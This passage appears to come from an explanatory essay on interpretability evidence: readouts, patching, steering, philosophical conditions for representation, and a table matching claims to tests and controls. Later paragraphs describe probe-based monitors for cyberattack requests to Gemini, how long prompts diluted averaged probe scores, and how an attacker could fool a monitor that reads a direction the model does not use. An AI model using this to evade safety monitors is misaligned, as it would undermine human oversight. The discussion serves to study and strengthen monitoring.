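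Eftekharizadeh also checked the size of the edits, which can differ even when the directions have equal length. For the state (3, 0.1), erasing the first coordinate removes 3 and erasing the second removes 0.1, although both directions have length one. Edit size mattered for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the only one to pass the preset test. It passed when the edit replaced the cue's component with its value under another cue, but these edits were roughly three times as large along the cue's direction as along the scrambled direction, and twelve times as large as along the random one.

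The failed controls justify the verdict "not established", and Eftekharizadeh claims no more than that. The largest effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. The edits changed one direction at one position and left the sentence about the expert in the prompt, where attention heads could read it again. The edits could therefore have left an explanation almost unchanged even if it relied heavily on the cue.

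### Information, use and error

Philosophers have asked a related question about when a state counts as a representation. In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses. The state must carry information about Z, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent Z.

Readouts test the first condition, and swaps of natural values test the second. Steering alone tests neither, as coordinate c shows. Testing the third condition requires looking at errors. Suppose that sarcastic praise in a negative review puts the three-coordinate model in the state (1, 1, 0), and it outputs 2. A probe that classifies the review as positive is then wrong about the review but right about how the model treats it. If copying the value of a from an ordinary negative review changes the output to −2, the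 wrong value of a explains the error. If the model's output had been right and only the probe wrong, the error would be in the probe.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the conditions to a small network that compares faces. One of the network's variables records whether two faces show the same expression. In one version of the network, this variable has the value for "same" although the expressions differ, and the output is wrong. The paper calls it natural to say that the network misrepresents the faces. Researchers can also create such errors on purpose, as in the Dallas case, where the model answered as though Dallas were in California.

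*Representation in large language models* leaves the third condition out of its definition on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's successes and failures. The condition is still useful as a test, because the property and a shortcut that tracks it often agree on correct answers and are most likely to differ on errors.

### What a monitor, an edit and an explanation need

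The table matches each claim with its test, the controls it needs and what a success would still leave open.

| Claim | Test | Controls | Still unshown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state carries Z | Readout on new examples | Scrambled labels, the raw input, an untrained model, changes to one factor at a time | Whether the model uses Z |
| The difference between two natural states matters here | Patch of the whole state | A source with the same value of Z, patches in both directions | Which part of the state matters |
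| The model uses Z along this direction | Patch along the direction, with the output predicted in advance | A direction fitted to scrambled labels, edits of equal size, a patch of the whole component | Whether other directions or routes would give the same result |
| This component is necessary | Removal | Several replacement values, with later layers both frozen and free to respond | What happens under other choices of what to hold fixed |
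| This vector controls the behaviour | Steering on new prompts | Random and scrambled-label vectors with equal side effects, several strengths, a plain instruction | Whether the model normally uses the direction |
| A wrong value of Z caused an error | Readout on the error, then a patch with the right value | Patches from unrelated runs | How the wrong value arose |

A monitor needs only the claim in the first row to hold, together with acceptable error rates on the traffic it will monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed monitors that the company now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. Because the model computes the states anyway, a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed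 to have a language model check each request. In the best arrangement, the system passes requests that the probe scores low, flags those it scores high, and has a language model decide the rest. When about 8% of requests went to the language model, this arrangement had a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over all tokens, many harmless tokens can outweigh a short harmful passage. Ten tokens that score 5 and 90 that score −0.1 average 0.41, but with 9,990 tokens at −0.1, the average falls to −0.09. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that take the highest score instead, and tested them on long harmless prompts as well as long attacks. Their methods did not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

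Kramár and colleagues judge the probes by missed attacks and false alarms, which is the right standard for a filter and requires no claim about what the model uses. Whether the model uses what the probe reads matters when someone tries to evade the monitor. A monitor that reads b works perfectly on ordinary inputs, but an attacker who finds an input with the state (1, −1, 0) gets the output of a positive input while the monitor reports a negative one. A monitor on a would be harder to fool in this way. Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that success on practical test tasks carries over to new conditions only if the tests have ruled out explanations that would fail there. They are replying to Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Gemini paper, and others who want to judge interpretability by such success.

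Justifying an edit requires the evidence in the steering row: that it works on new prompts, how much else it changes, and whether a plain instruction would do better. The model doesn't have to use the direction normally, so a push along c would be acceptable if it had no harmful side effects. But the edit does have to separate the concept from others. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier still works if the state's coordinates are mixed together, provided the two classes remain linearly separable. Steering requires the concept's own subspace to stay separate from the rest, and changing a single fact requires finding the element that holds it.

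An explanation of how the model reached an answer needs the most evidence about its normal operation. The researcher should show that the information is present on the prompts in question and that swapping its natural values gives outputs predicted in advance. Equally large swaps along a direction derived from scrambled labels should not give those outputs. Even then, the result supports an explanation only for the places, directions and prompts tested, and the model may also reach the same answer by a second route. Steering can add support if the steered states stay within the natural range, but an explanation can be right even if no fixed vector controls the behaviour, as in the model that multiplies m by t.
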